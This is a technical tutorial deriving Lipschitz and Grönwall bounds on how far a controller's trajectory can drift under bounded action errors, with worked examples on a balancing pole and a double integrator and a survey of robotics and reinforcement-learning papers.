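# Lipschitz and Grönwall Bounds on Trajectory Divergence from Bounded Action Errors

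## Controllers, small action errors and two runs that separate

A controller is a rule that takes the current condition of a system and returns what to do next. Examples include a thermostat and a neural network that moves a robot arm. The action taken is rarely exactly what the designer intended, because a sensor may read slightly high or a motor may deliver a little less than the command. A single error may do no harm, but every action changes the condition on which the next action depends, so the error carries forward, and a run of several hundred steps can end far from where it should have.

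Lipschitz and Grönwall bounds limit how far the two runs can separate over many steps. They combine a limit on the error in each action with a limit on how much one step of the system can stretch an existing difference. The limit on stretching is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, and the inequality that extends it from one step to many is named after Thomas Grönwall.

Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, show two runs diverging in practice. They took a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and compressed its weights from 16 bits each to 2. Both versions had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, starting from the same initial state and with the same random noise. The full-precision network opened it, but the 2-bit network reached for the upper drawer and stalled. Their explanation is that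 the compressed network's slightly different actions bring the arm into a situation absent from the data used for the compression, where the network makes larger errors and deviates further.

### The closed loop in symbols

The state $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at step $t$, and the action $u_t$ is the list of numbers the controller sends. For example, the system could be a pole balancing on a motorised base. We simplify its state to one number, the tilt, so $x = 1$ means the pole leans one degree to the right (a real pole's state also includes its angular velocity). The action is the motor command, and $u = -0.6$ pushes the pole to the left.

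The dynamics $f$ give the next state from the current state and action:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

We model the pole as $f(x,u) = 1.2x + 0.5u$. The lean grows by a fifth at each step without a command, and each unit of command shifts it by half a degree.

A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state. With $\pi(x) = -0.6x$, a tilt of 1 always produces the command $-0.6$, whereas a stochastic policy would draw the command from a probability distribution. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, which maps each state to the next. Here the closed loop is $1.2x - 0.3x = 0.9x$, so the controlled pole's tilt shrinks by a tenth each step.

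A norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, measures the size of a list of numbers, and the distance between two states is the norm of their difference. The Euclidean norm of $(3,4)$ is 5, while its maximum norm, the largest absolute value of any entry, is 4. The choice of norm matters when using an error figure from another source. An error of 0.1 on each of seven robot joints is 0.1 in the maximum norm but about 0.26 in the Euclidean norm.

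The Lipschitz constant of a map $g$ is the smallest number $\ell$ with $\lVert g(x) - g(y)\rVert \le \ell\,\lVert x-y\rVert$ for all $x$ and $y$. $L$ denotes this constant for the closed loop. If the closed loop multiplies every tilt by 0.9, tilts of 1 and 3 degrees become 0.9 and 2.7 degrees. The gap between them shrinks from 2 degrees to 1.8, so $L = 0.9$.

The input gain $B$ is the largest change in the next state per unit change in the action. For the pole, it is 0.5. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, also use separate Lipschitz constants of the dynamics for the state and the input. Their test vehicle has an input gain of 0.1 because its sampling time is 0.1 and its commands act only on the velocities.

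### Two runs from one start

Start two copies of the system in the same state. The ideal run follows the intended policy exactly:

$$x^*_{t+1} = f(x^*_t, \pi(x^*_t)), \qquad x^*_0 = x_0.$$

The disturbed run takes actions that are slightly off:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad \lVert u_t - \pi(x_t)\rVert \le \delta \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

The number $\delta$ is the action error, and the distance between the two states is the drift, $e_t = \lVert x_t - x^*_t\rVert$, which starts at $e_0 = 0$. Here is the pole from a tilt of one degree, with every command 0.1 too far to the right:

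| Step | Ideal state | Disturbed state | Intended action at the disturbed state | Action taken | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.600 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | −0.570 | −0.470 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.905 | −0.543 | −0.443 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.865 | −0.519 | −0.419 | 0.136 |

The definition of $\delta$ compares the disturbed run's action with the action the intended policy would return at the same state, not with the ideal run's action at the same time. At step 1, the disturbed run is at a tilt of 0.95, where the intended policy would return $-0.570$. The disturbed run takes $-0.470$ instead, so the action error is 0.1. The ideal run takes $-0.540$ at that step, so the gap between the two runs' actions is 0.07.

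The original papers use different notation from this section. Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, also start a learned policy and an expert from the same state, but they write $e$ for the policy error and $\delta$ for the state deviation, nearly the reverse of the usage here. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) uses $z_t$ for the deviation and $e_t$ for the bounded action error. Al Makdah and colleagues use $\delta_t$ for a sensor disturbance.

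### Where the action errors come from

A wrong sensor reading is the first place to look. Suppose the true state is $s$ but the controller receives $\hat s$, somewhere in a small set $B(s)$ around it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines a number $U_s$ for this case:

$$U_s \ge \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\hat s) - \pi(s)\rVert.$$

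Any such $U_s$ can serve as the action error at $s$. The usual way to compute one is a convex relaxation, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with simpler upper and lower bounds valid for every observation in the set. Searching the set for the worst observation is not enough, because the search may miss it and give a value that is too small.

More crudely, if the policy has Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ and the reading is off by at most $\zeta$, the action is off by at most $\alpha\zeta$. For the vehicle of Al Makdah and colleagues, the expert controller has $\alpha = 0.51$ and the disturbed experiments use $\zeta = 0.5$, so the action changes by at most 0.255.

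Imitation produces action errors even with perfect sensors, because the learner fits a policy to recordings of an expert and the fit is imperfect. The action error is the distance between the two policies' actions at the same state. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe the compounding error problem, in which small errors add up and push the learner off course until the trajectories differ by much more than the actions did on the expert's data. The relevant error lies along the learner's own trajectory. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025), the largest deviation between the two policies on that trajectory controls the gap between trajectories.

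Sensor error and imitation error can occur together, and Al Makdah and colleagues add their bounds. If the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert everywhere in the region of interest, the total action error is at most $\alpha\zeta + \varepsilon$. Lowering $\alpha$ can raise $\varepsilon$. When they capped the learned policy's Lipschitz constant at 0.1, a sensor error of 0.5 could change the action by at most 0.05. But the policy could then no longer copy the expert, whose Lipschitz constant is 0.51, and it tracked its reference path about as poorly with perfect sensors as with disturbed ones.

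Engineers also replace controllers on purpose, usually to fit a network onto small hardware. One way is to quantise the network, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, define the guaranteed quantisation error as the largest output gap between a network and its quantised copy over a given set of inputs. To compute it, they merge the two networks into one whose output is the difference between theirs, then bound that output. Their example network has one input, one output and three hidden layers of 50 units. Cutting its weights to four decimal places shrank the network from 35.0 to 19.6 kilobytes, with a guaranteed error of 0.5008 for inputs between 0 and 1. The weights were random and the network did not control anything, so this error does not indicate how large $\delta$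 would be in a real controller.

For robots, the available values of $\delta$ are mostly measurements. *ActQuant* (2026) ran a quantised robot policy for 50 episodes and compared its action at every visited state with the one the 16-bit original would have taken. The root-mean-square difference rose from 0.076 early in the episodes to 0.116 late. These averages are useful evidence, but they don't bound the error at the worst step, which $\delta$ must cover. Proved bounds do cover the worst case, but they can be much larger than the actual error. For a network whose output is the solution of an equation, *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) proves that 8-bit weights move the solution by at most 18%, and the measured movement was much smaller. If $\delta$ is overestimated in this way, the bound on drift will be too large as well.

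Finally, the hardware may not carry out the controller's action exactly. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, formalised two versions of this. In one, an adversary adds a perturbation to the chosen action. In the other, an adversarial action replaces the chosen one with some fixed probability. Only an added perturbation of limited size fits a small $\delta$, because a replacement can differ from the chosen action by the full width of the action range. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, use the additive version and limit every component of the perturbation to at most $\epsilon$. The causes they list include control errors, external disturbances and the gap between a simulator and the real machine. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning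 Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) adds limited motor power and actuator failure. A dead motor produces an error as large as the command itself, which is still bounded, but a drift bound based on it is unlikely to be of much use.

### What a per-step certificate covers

A per-step certificate is a proof that, in one state $s$ at one step, the controller's action stays within $\delta$ of $\pi(s)$ as long as the sensor error is within a permitted size. This guarantee does not involve the dynamics $f$, so it would still hold at the same inputs if the same network controlled a different machine.

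If the controller chooses from a finite list of actions, the certificate can be much stronger. The method in *CROP* (2021) computes a radius for each state within which a perturbation of the observation leaves the action unchanged. That amounts to $\delta = 0$, and if it holds at every step, then in a deterministic system the disturbed run is the ideal run. In some settings of the video game Pong, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports this certificate for all actions, which also certifies the total reward from the tested starting conditions. Once some steps lack it, every combination of possible actions needs its own run. With two candidates at each of 20 steps, that is already more than a million. (The paper prints the count for $n$ uncertified states with $m$ actions each as $n^m$; it should be $m^n$.)

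Continuous actions do not avoid the problem this way, because the action can nearly always change slightly. After one step, the disturbed run is in a slightly different state from the ideal run, and the certificate at the old state does not apply there. A chain of certificates has to cover the states the disturbed run reaches. The compressed robot of Chen and colleagues failed for this reason. The quantiser had kept errors small on frames from human demonstrations, but the robot then encountered frames unlike them.

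Even a certificate that holds at every state does not cover how the errors affect the system. In the experiments of *DyQ-VLA* (2026), a robot recovered from an action offset injected at one step but failed when the same offset was injected at another. Changing only the direction of the offset also changed the outcome. For the same reason, Al Makdah and colleagues warn that a robustness guarantee for a controller as a static input-output map may not make the closed loop robust.

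Some certificates cover a whole episode, but they bound its reward. The 2020 work on perturbed observations left this problem open for continuous actions, because bounding the reward requires some knowledge of the dynamics. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) derives lower bounds on the expected utility of the accumulated reward for policies smoothed with random noise. Such a guarantee does not establish where the state is, and it is even less informative when the reward is a discounted return, which gives later steps less weight.

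The pole example shows how widely drift can vary under the same per-step certificate. The pole starts upright, so the ideal run stays at zero, and every command errs by 0.1 to the right. Under $\pi(x) = -0.6x$, the tilt grows to just under half a degree after 50 steps and settles there. Under the weaker policy $\pi(x) = -0.2x$, the closed loop multiplies the tilt by 1.1 at each step. With the same $\delta$, the linear formula then gives a tilt of 58 degrees after 50 steps, more than 100 times as much. A real pole would stop following that formula well before then.

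A bound on how far apart the ideal and disturbed runs can be after $H$ steps depends on $\delta$, the input gain $B$ and the constant $L$, which enters through the growth factor $(L^H - 1)/(L - 1)$.

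## Deriving the bound step by step

### From one step to the next

At step $t$ the two runs are a distance $e_t$ apart. One step later the disturbed run is at $f(x_t, u_t)$ and the ideal run is at $f(x^*_t, \pi(x^*_t))$. These expressions differ in both the state and the action, so neither $L$ nor $B$ can compare them directly. The way around this is to bring in a third point, $f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$, which the disturbed run would have reached if it had taken the intended action at this one step. Subtract that point and add it back:

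$$x_{t+1} - x^*_{t+1} = \big[f(x_t,u_t) - f(x_t,\pi(x_t))\big] + \big[f(x_t,\pi(x_t)) - f(x^*_t,\pi(x^*_t))\big].$$

Inside the first bracket the state is the same and the actions differ by at most $\delta$, so its size is at most $B\delta$. Inside the second bracket both terms come from the closed loop, applied to two states $e_t$ apart, so its size is at most $L e_t$. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives

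$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + B\delta.$$

For the pole with $\pi(x) = -0.6x$, $L$ is 0.9 and $B\delta$ is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The drift at step 1 was 0.05, so the drift at step 2 can be at most $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.095$, which equals the actual drift.

Inserting $f(x^*_t, u_t)$ as the third point instead gives a recursion that uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics alone, without the controller's corrections, and the gap between the two runs' actions at the same time step. This version suits a plan fixed in advance. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a self-driving car that plans all its commands before each episode. If $L_x$ and $L_u$ are the Lipschitz constants of the car's dynamics in the state and the command, its paths in consecutive episodes differ after $T$ steps by at most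 $L_u(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{T-1})$ times the largest change in any command. Pedestrians react to the car, so this gap enters a second recursion for their movements, and the result determines how much the planner must widen its safety radius around them.

When a controller reacts to the state, leaving out its corrections can greatly increase the gap between two runs. The pole's dynamics alone have a Lipschitz constant of 1.2. Suppose the motor replayed a recorded list of commands, each 0.1 too far to the right. Nothing would correct the growing tilt. The linear formula puts the two runs more than 2,000 degrees apart after 50 steps, which only means that the pole fell over early on. With feedback, the same errors leave a gap of under half a degree.

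### Adding up the steps

Starting from $e_0 = 0$, applying the recursion repeatedly gives

$$e_1 \le B\delta, \qquad e_2 \le B\delta(1 + L), \qquad e_3 \le B\delta(1 + L + L^2),$$

and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le B\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

Each term corresponds to one action error. The first error contributes $L^{H-1}$ because each of the $H-1$ later steps can multiply it by up to $L$. The last error contributes 1 because no steps follow it.

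To add the terms up, call the sum $S$. Multiplying by $L$ raises every power by one, so $LS$ and $S$ share all their terms except the $L^H$ at the top of one and the 1 at the bottom of the other. Hence $LS - S = L^H - 1$, and for $L \ne 1$

$$e_H \le B\delta\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

When $L$ is above 1, the bound soon grows by a factor of about $L$ per step. When $L = 1$, the fraction is undefined, but the sum it came from equals $H$, so the bound is $B\delta H$ and grows linearly. When $L$ is below 1, the fraction is easier to read as $(1 - L^H)/(1 - L)$. It never exceeds $1/(1-L)$, so the drift stays below $B\delta/(1-L)$ however long the run lasts. For the pole, this ceiling is $0.05/0.1$, or half a degree.

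Here are the bounds for three values of $L$, all with $B\delta = 0.01$:

| Steps | $L = 0.95$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 3,458 |

The largest entry is less than three times the smallest at 20 steps, but more than 17,000 times the smallest at 200 steps. A short trial run is therefore a poor way to tell which column a system belongs in.

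If the two runs start in different states, the initial gap $e_0$ also goes through all $H$ steps, and the bound becomes

$$e_H \le L^H e_0 + B\delta\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $L$ below 1, the initial gap fades. With the pole's $L = 0.9$, about half a percent of it is left after 50 steps. For $L$ above 1, the initial gap can matter as much as all the action errors together. At $L = 1.05$, an initial gap of 0.2 can grow to 26.3 after 100 steps, even with perfect actions. Starting with no gap, 100 action errors with $B\delta = 0.01$ can produce a gap slightly smaller than that.

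### A system that reaches the bound

The derivation used inequalities at every step, so one might suspect that the result is larger than any real drift. In general it can be, but not for every system. Take

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 0.01,$$

where $d_t$ is the effect of the action error on the next state. The closed loop has $L = 1.05$, and $B\delta = 0.01$. In the ideal run every $d_t$ is zero. Let the disturbed run have $d_t = 0.01$ at every step, as a sensor with a constant offset might produce. Subtracting one run from the other gives

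$$e_{t+1} = 1.05\,e_t + 0.01,$$

with an equals sign. The drift is 0.33 at step 20, 2.1 at step 50 and 26 at step 100, which is the $L = 1.05$ column of the table.

Most of this drift comes from the early errors. The first ten errors account for 39% of the drift at step 100, the first fifty for 92%, and the last ten for less than 0.5%, so making the controller more accurate late in the run would barely reduce it.

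The same construction, which multiplies the state by $L$ at each step and adds $B\delta$, works for any values of $L$, $B$ and $\delta$. So no smaller bound that uses only these constants and the horizon can hold for all systems. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) notes that a more general inequality, which it uses to compare two training runs from the same initial parameters, is also tight, because a sequence that satisfies the assumption with equality attains the bound.

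However, a particular controller may drift less than this. If the errors in the same system alternate between $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, they largely cancel and the drift at step 100 is only 0.64. Both cases have the same $L$, $B$ and $\delta$, so a smaller bound would require another assumption, such as a limit on how long the errors can keep the same sign.

### The longest horizon for a given margin

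In practice an engineer often knows how much drift is acceptable and wants to know how long the controller can run. Suppose the ideal run stays at least a distance $r$ from the nearest obstacle. For $L$ above 1, the drift is certain to stay within $r$ if

$$B\delta\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \le r.$$

Multiplying by $(L-1)/(B\delta)$, adding 1 and taking logarithms gives

$$H \le \frac{\log\!\big(1 + (L-1)\,r/(B\delta)\big)}{\log L}.$$

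For the scalar system with $r = 1$, the right-hand side is $\log 6/\log 1.05 \approx 36.7$, so the guarantee holds for 36 steps. Halving the action error raises the right-hand side to $\log 11/\log 1.05 \approx 49.1$, which extends the guarantee by only 13 steps. Once the error is small, each further halving adds about 14 steps, because $\log 2/\log 1.05 \approx 14.2$.

The next table shows how many steps the guarantee covers, again with $r = 1$:

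| $L$ | $B\delta = 0.01$ | $B\delta = 0.005$ | $B\delta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 36 | 49 | 80 |
| 1.025 | 50 | 72 | 131 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At $L = 1$ the formula reduces to $H \le r/(B\delta)$, so halving the error doubles the horizon. At $L = 1.05$, cutting the error to a tenth extends the horizon to 80 steps, while lowering $L$ to 1 and leaving the error alone extends it to 100. This is a good reason to improve the stability of the closed loop before the precision of the controller, if both are possible.

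When $L$ is below 1, the drift always stays below $B\delta/(1-L)$, so there is no limit on the number of steps if the margin $r$ is at least that large. For a smaller margin, the formula still applies because both logarithms are negative. In the pole example, the drift stays below 0.5 degrees, and a margin of 0.3 degrees allows 8 steps.

### Grönwall's inequality

The recursion is a simple case of a result that mathematicians use throughout the study of differential equations. Thomas Hakon Grönwall, who was Swedish and spelled his name Gronwall after he moved to the United States, published it in 1919 in a note on how the solutions of differential equations change with a parameter. Dixon and McKee (1984), in *Repeated Integral Inequalities*, give his result as follows. Let $y$ be a continuous, non-negative function on the interval from 0 to $T$, and let $a$ and $c$ be non-negative constants.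 If

$$y(t) \le a + c\int_0^t y(s)\,ds \quad \text{for all } t \text{ in the interval, then} \quad y(t) \le a\,e^{ct}.$$

Grönwall's inequality turns a bound on $y$ that depends on its own past values into one that depends only on known quantities. Richard Bellman proved a more general integral form in 1943, and the result is often called the Grönwall–Bellman inequality.

Accounts of the lemma's origin differ slightly. *A Discrete Stochastic Gronwall Lemma* (Kruse and Scheutzow, 2016) traces it to a differential form in the 1919 article. *Discrete Versions of Gronwall's Lemma and Their Application to the Numerical Analysis* (Emmrich, 1999) describes the original as an integral inequality, which is consistent with the statement above.

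The discrete version replaces the function with a sequence and the integral with a sum. By the time Dixon and McKee (1986) described such inequalities as discrete Gronwall inequalities, researchers had already applied them extensively to finite difference equations. In the form that Kruse and Scheutzow prove, if the numbers $g_k$ are non-negative and every $n \ge 0$ satisfies

$$y_n \le f_n + \sum_{k<n} g_k\,y_k,$$

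then

$$y_n \le f_n + \sum_{k<n} f_k\,g_k \prod_{k<j<n}(1 + g_j).$$

Subtracting $e_t$ from both sides of the recursion and summing over the steps gives $e_n \le nB\delta + (L-1)\sum_{k<n} e_k$, which fits this form with $f_n = nB\delta$ and every $g_k = L - 1$. The conclusion then simplifies to $B\delta(L^n - 1)/(L-1)$ again. A popular shortcut for nondecreasing $f_n$, $y_n \le f_n\prod_{j<n}(1+g_j)$, gives only the looser bound $nB\delta L^n$. For the scalar system at step 100, that bound is 131.5, about five times the true worst case of 26.1.

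The $g_k$ must be non-negative, which rules out $L$ below 1. Without this condition, the conclusion can be false. With $g_0 = -0.5$, $f_0 = f_1 = 1$, $y_0 = 0$ and $y_1 = 1$, the assumption holds, since $y_1 \le 1 - 0.5 \times 0$, but the conclusion would be $y_1 \le 0.5$. The proof fails because multiplying an upper bound on $y_k$ by a negative $g_k$ gives a lower bound on $g_k y_k$, and the proof requires an upper bound.

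Emmrich avoids the problem by working with the differences between successive terms directly. If

$$\frac{a_{n+1} - a_n}{h} \le g + \lambda a_n$$

for a step size $h$ and constants $g$ and $\lambda$ with $1 + \lambda h > 0$, then

$$a_n \le (1+\lambda h)^n a_0 + \frac{(1+\lambda h)^n - 1}{\lambda}\,g.$$

Setting $L = 1 + \lambda h$ and $B\delta = hg$ turns this into the drift bound, including the term for different starting states. Since $\lambda$ may be negative, the bound also covers a closed loop that brings states together. Emmrich knew of no earlier statement of the lemma in this difference form, although the sum form was well known.

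Many papers then replace the power with an exponential. Since $1 + z \le e^z$ for every $z$, the factor $L^H$ is at most $e^{(L-1)H}$, and for $L$ above 1

$$e_H \le B\delta\,\frac{e^{(L-1)H} - 1}{L-1}.$$

The exponential form is easier to manipulate but looser. For the scalar system, $1.05^{100}$ is about 131.5 while $e^5$ is about 148.4, so the drift bound at step 100 rises from 26.1 to 29.5. The difference is small only because 1.05 is close to 1. With $L = 2$ and 10 steps, the power is 1,024 and the exponential is about 22,026. Since the recursion has an exact solution, there is little reason to use the exponential when the bound's numerical value matters.

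### Continuous time and shorter control periods

A physical system moves continuously, and the controller's steps are only the moments at which someone chose to look at it. Let $\lambda$ limit how fast two undisturbed solutions can separate, as a proportion of the distance between them, and let an action error of $\delta$ change the velocity of the state by at most $b\delta$. The drift then grows at a rate of at most $\lambda e + b\delta$. From equal starting states, after a time $T$,

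$$e(T) \le b\delta\,\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1}{\lambda}.$$

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, prove this bound with the error of a learned model in place of $b\delta$. Their proof adds and subtracts the same term inside an integral, as the discrete proof does without the integral, and then applies Grönwall's lemma. They use the bound to explain why a network can match a system's velocities closely in training and still produce diverging trajectories, since a small error keeps the bound small only for a short time if the network's Lipschitz constant is large.

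The Lipschitz constant of the velocity is always a valid $\lambda$, but it can give a loose bound. The equation $dx/dt = -x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the resulting bound grows like $e^T$, even though any two solutions approach each other. The best rate here is $\lambda = -1$, which gives a bound that stays below $b\delta$ for all time. This problem does not arise in the same way in discrete time, because a map that brings all states closer has a Lipschitz constant below 1.

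The stretching need not be proportional to the distance either. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) considers a machine that has lost part of its control authority, such as a ship that can no longer steer as sharply. It bounds the deviation between trajectories whose commands differ by at most $\epsilon$, and uses that bound to shrink or enlarge a precomputed set of reachable states while the machine is running. The paper's inequality extends Bihari's inequality and allows the separation rate to depend on the distance through any continuous, positive, non-decreasing function $w$. If $w$ levels off at large distances, the bound eventually grows linearly. If $w$ is the distance itself, the inequality reduces to the Grönwall–Bellman form, and with constant rates it gives $(e_0 + b\delta T)e^{\lambda T}$.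 Like the discrete shortcut, this bound is loose. At $\lambda T = 5$ and $e_0 = 0$, it is about five times the exact solution.

Running the controller more often might look like a way to stop the growth, since a shorter step brings $L$ closer to 1. To see what happens, fix the physical system, the action error $\delta$ and the rate $\lambda$, and look at the state every $h$ seconds. One step then stretches distances by at most $L = e^{\lambda h}$, and the action errors within it add at most $B\delta = b\delta(e^{\lambda h} - 1)/\lambda$. There are $T/h$ steps. Putting these into the discrete bound gives

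$$b\delta\,\frac{e^{\lambda h}-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1}{e^{\lambda h} - 1} = b\delta\,\frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda},$$

and $h$ has cancelled. Suppose the scalar system takes ten steps a second, so that 100 steps last ten seconds:

| Control period | Steps in 10 s | $L$ per step | $B\delta$ per step | Drift bound at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 | 1.0500 | 0.01000 | 26.1 |
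| 0.05 s | 200 | 1.0247 | 0.00494 | 26.1 |
| 0.01 s | 1,000 | 1.0049 | 0.00098 | 26.1 |

At the shortest period, the bound after 100 steps is only 0.13, but those steps cover one second instead of ten. Controllers with different periods should therefore be compared at the same physical time. A faster controller can still be better because it acts on more recent readings, but the improvement has to appear in the bound as a smaller $\lambda$ or $\delta$.

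Smaller steps help when the error per step shrinks faster than the step size $h$. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same recursion for a numerical solver, whose error per step is at most $\kappa h^{p+1}$ for a method of order $p$. Over a fixed time $\alpha$, with a stretching factor of $1 + \gamma h$ per step, these errors add up to at most $\kappa h^p(e^{\gamma\alpha} - 1)/\gamma$. For a method of order 4, halving the step divides this bound by 16 but leaves the exponential factor unchanged. A persistent action error behaves like the case $p = 0$, because its effect per step shrinks in proportion to $h$ while the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/h$.

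Frequent observation also tightens the bound if it resets the comparison. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) choose both a patient's treatment and the time of the next clinical interaction. They use Grönwall's inequality to bound how far the patient's state can move from its last observed value between interactions, and they tighten the safety limit by that amount. Because each observation restarts the comparison from the patient's actual state, the exponential covers only the time since the last interaction, and a shorter interval gives a smaller bound. Observing a disturbed run does not reset its drift from an ideal run, because observation does not move the state back to where the ideal run would be.

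## The Lipschitz constant of the closed loop

### Three numbers called L

Papers on drift use the letter $L$ for three different numbers, and confusing them can change a bound by a factor of millions. The first is $L_x$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state when the action is held fixed. The second is the composed bound $L_x + B L_\pi$, where $L_\pi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. The third is the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map, which is the $L$ used in the drift bound.

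The composed bound comes from treating the state and the action separately:

$$\lVert f(x,\pi(x)) - f(y,\pi(y))\rVert \le L_x\lVert x-y\rVert + B\,\lVert \pi(x)-\pi(y)\rVert \le (L_x + B L_\pi)\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

So $L$ is never larger than $L_x + BL_\pi$, but it can be much smaller. If the pole's motor has twice the effect, the dynamics are $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$. With the policy $u_t = -0.7x_t$, the composed bound is $1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9$. The closed loop is $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - 0.7x_t = 0.5x_t$, so its true constant is 0.5. After 20 steps, the growth factor is about 418,000 using 1.9 and about 2 using 0.5.

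The difference arises because $L_\pi$ measures how strongly the policy reacts but not in which direction. The policy $u = +0.7x$, which pushes the pole the way it is already falling, has the same $L_\pi$, and its closed loop multiplies the tilt by 1.9. The composed bound must hold for both policies, so it gets looser as the controller improves. With $u = -1.2x$, the pole is upright after one step, so the true constant is 0, but the composed bound is 2.4. Since the composed bound is never below $L_x$, it can't show that feedback has stabilised a system whose $L_x$ is 1 or more.

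The composed bound is still good enough for some purposes. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) restricts its policies to functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant so that the closed loop has a finite constant. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) uses a variant with a single constant $L_f$ for the state and action together, which gives $L_f\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2}$. The paper prints $L_\pi$ without the square, which makes the constant too small when $L_\pi$ is above 1. This variant also ignores the direction of the feedback, and it gives 1.91 for the pole.

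*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives a continuous-time version. It computes boxes that are certain to contain the state. The exact rate at which these boxes can widen is hard to find with a neural network in the loop, so the paper bounds it by the open-loop rate plus the input gain times a Lipschitz bound for the network.

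Later steps in a calculation can also discard signs. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) checks the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with no negative off-diagonal entries to certify that trajectories approach each other. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, point out that this test replaces the original off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. A 10-by-10 matrix whose entries are all $-1$ has no positive eigenvalue, but after the replacement its largest eigenvalue is 8, so the test fails.

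$L_x$ can be the right constant even when the controller uses feedback. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, run a noise-free model alongside a noisy real system. At each step the controller computes a command from the real state and sends it to both. For a linear system with state matrix $A$ and noise $w_t$, subtracting one run from the other cancels the command, so the gap $e_t$ (a vector here) follows $e_{t+1} = Ae_t + w_t$. The feedback steers the real system but does not reduce the gap. Feedback can reduce the gap only if each run's action depends on its own state, as in the ideal and disturbed runs of the drift bound.

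### A double integrator over 100 steps

Consider a vehicle on a straight track, with position $x_1$ in metres and velocity $x_2$ in metres per second. The command is an acceleration that the vehicle holds for 0.1 seconds. Engineers call this system a double integrator, because position is the integral of velocity and velocity is the integral of acceleration. The test vehicle of Al Makdah and colleagues is nearly the same system, with two directions of travel instead of one. In matrix form,

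$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,\qquad A = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{bmatrix}0.005\\ 0.1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The policy $u = -(x_1 + 1.5x_2)$ brings the vehicle to rest at position 0. Substituting it gives the closed-loop matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix}0.995 & 0.0925\\ -0.1 & 0.85\end{bmatrix}.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the norm of its matrix, meaning the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. In the Euclidean norm, $A$ has norm 1.0512, $B$ has norm 0.1001 and the policy has norm $\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.803$. The composed constant is therefore $1.0512 + 0.1001 \times 1.803 \approx 1.232$, and the drift bound after 100 steps is

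$$0.1001\,\delta \times \frac{1.232^{100} - 1}{0.232} \approx 4.9\times 10^8\,\delta.$$

If each command is off by up to 0.01 m/s², this bound allows the vehicle to be about 4,900 kilometres off course after ten seconds.

The norm of $M$ itself is about 1.0001. The growth factor is then about 100.5, and the drift bound falls to $10\,\delta$, or 10 centimetres.

The actual drift is smaller still. Suppose every command is too large by $\delta$. The vehicle can only come to rest where its total acceleration is zero, and there $-x_1 + \delta = 0$. So it settles at an offset of exactly $\delta$, one centimetre in this example, after overshooting by a little under 3%. An error that switches sign at the right moments can produce a slightly larger drift than this constant error does, about $1.12\,\delta$.

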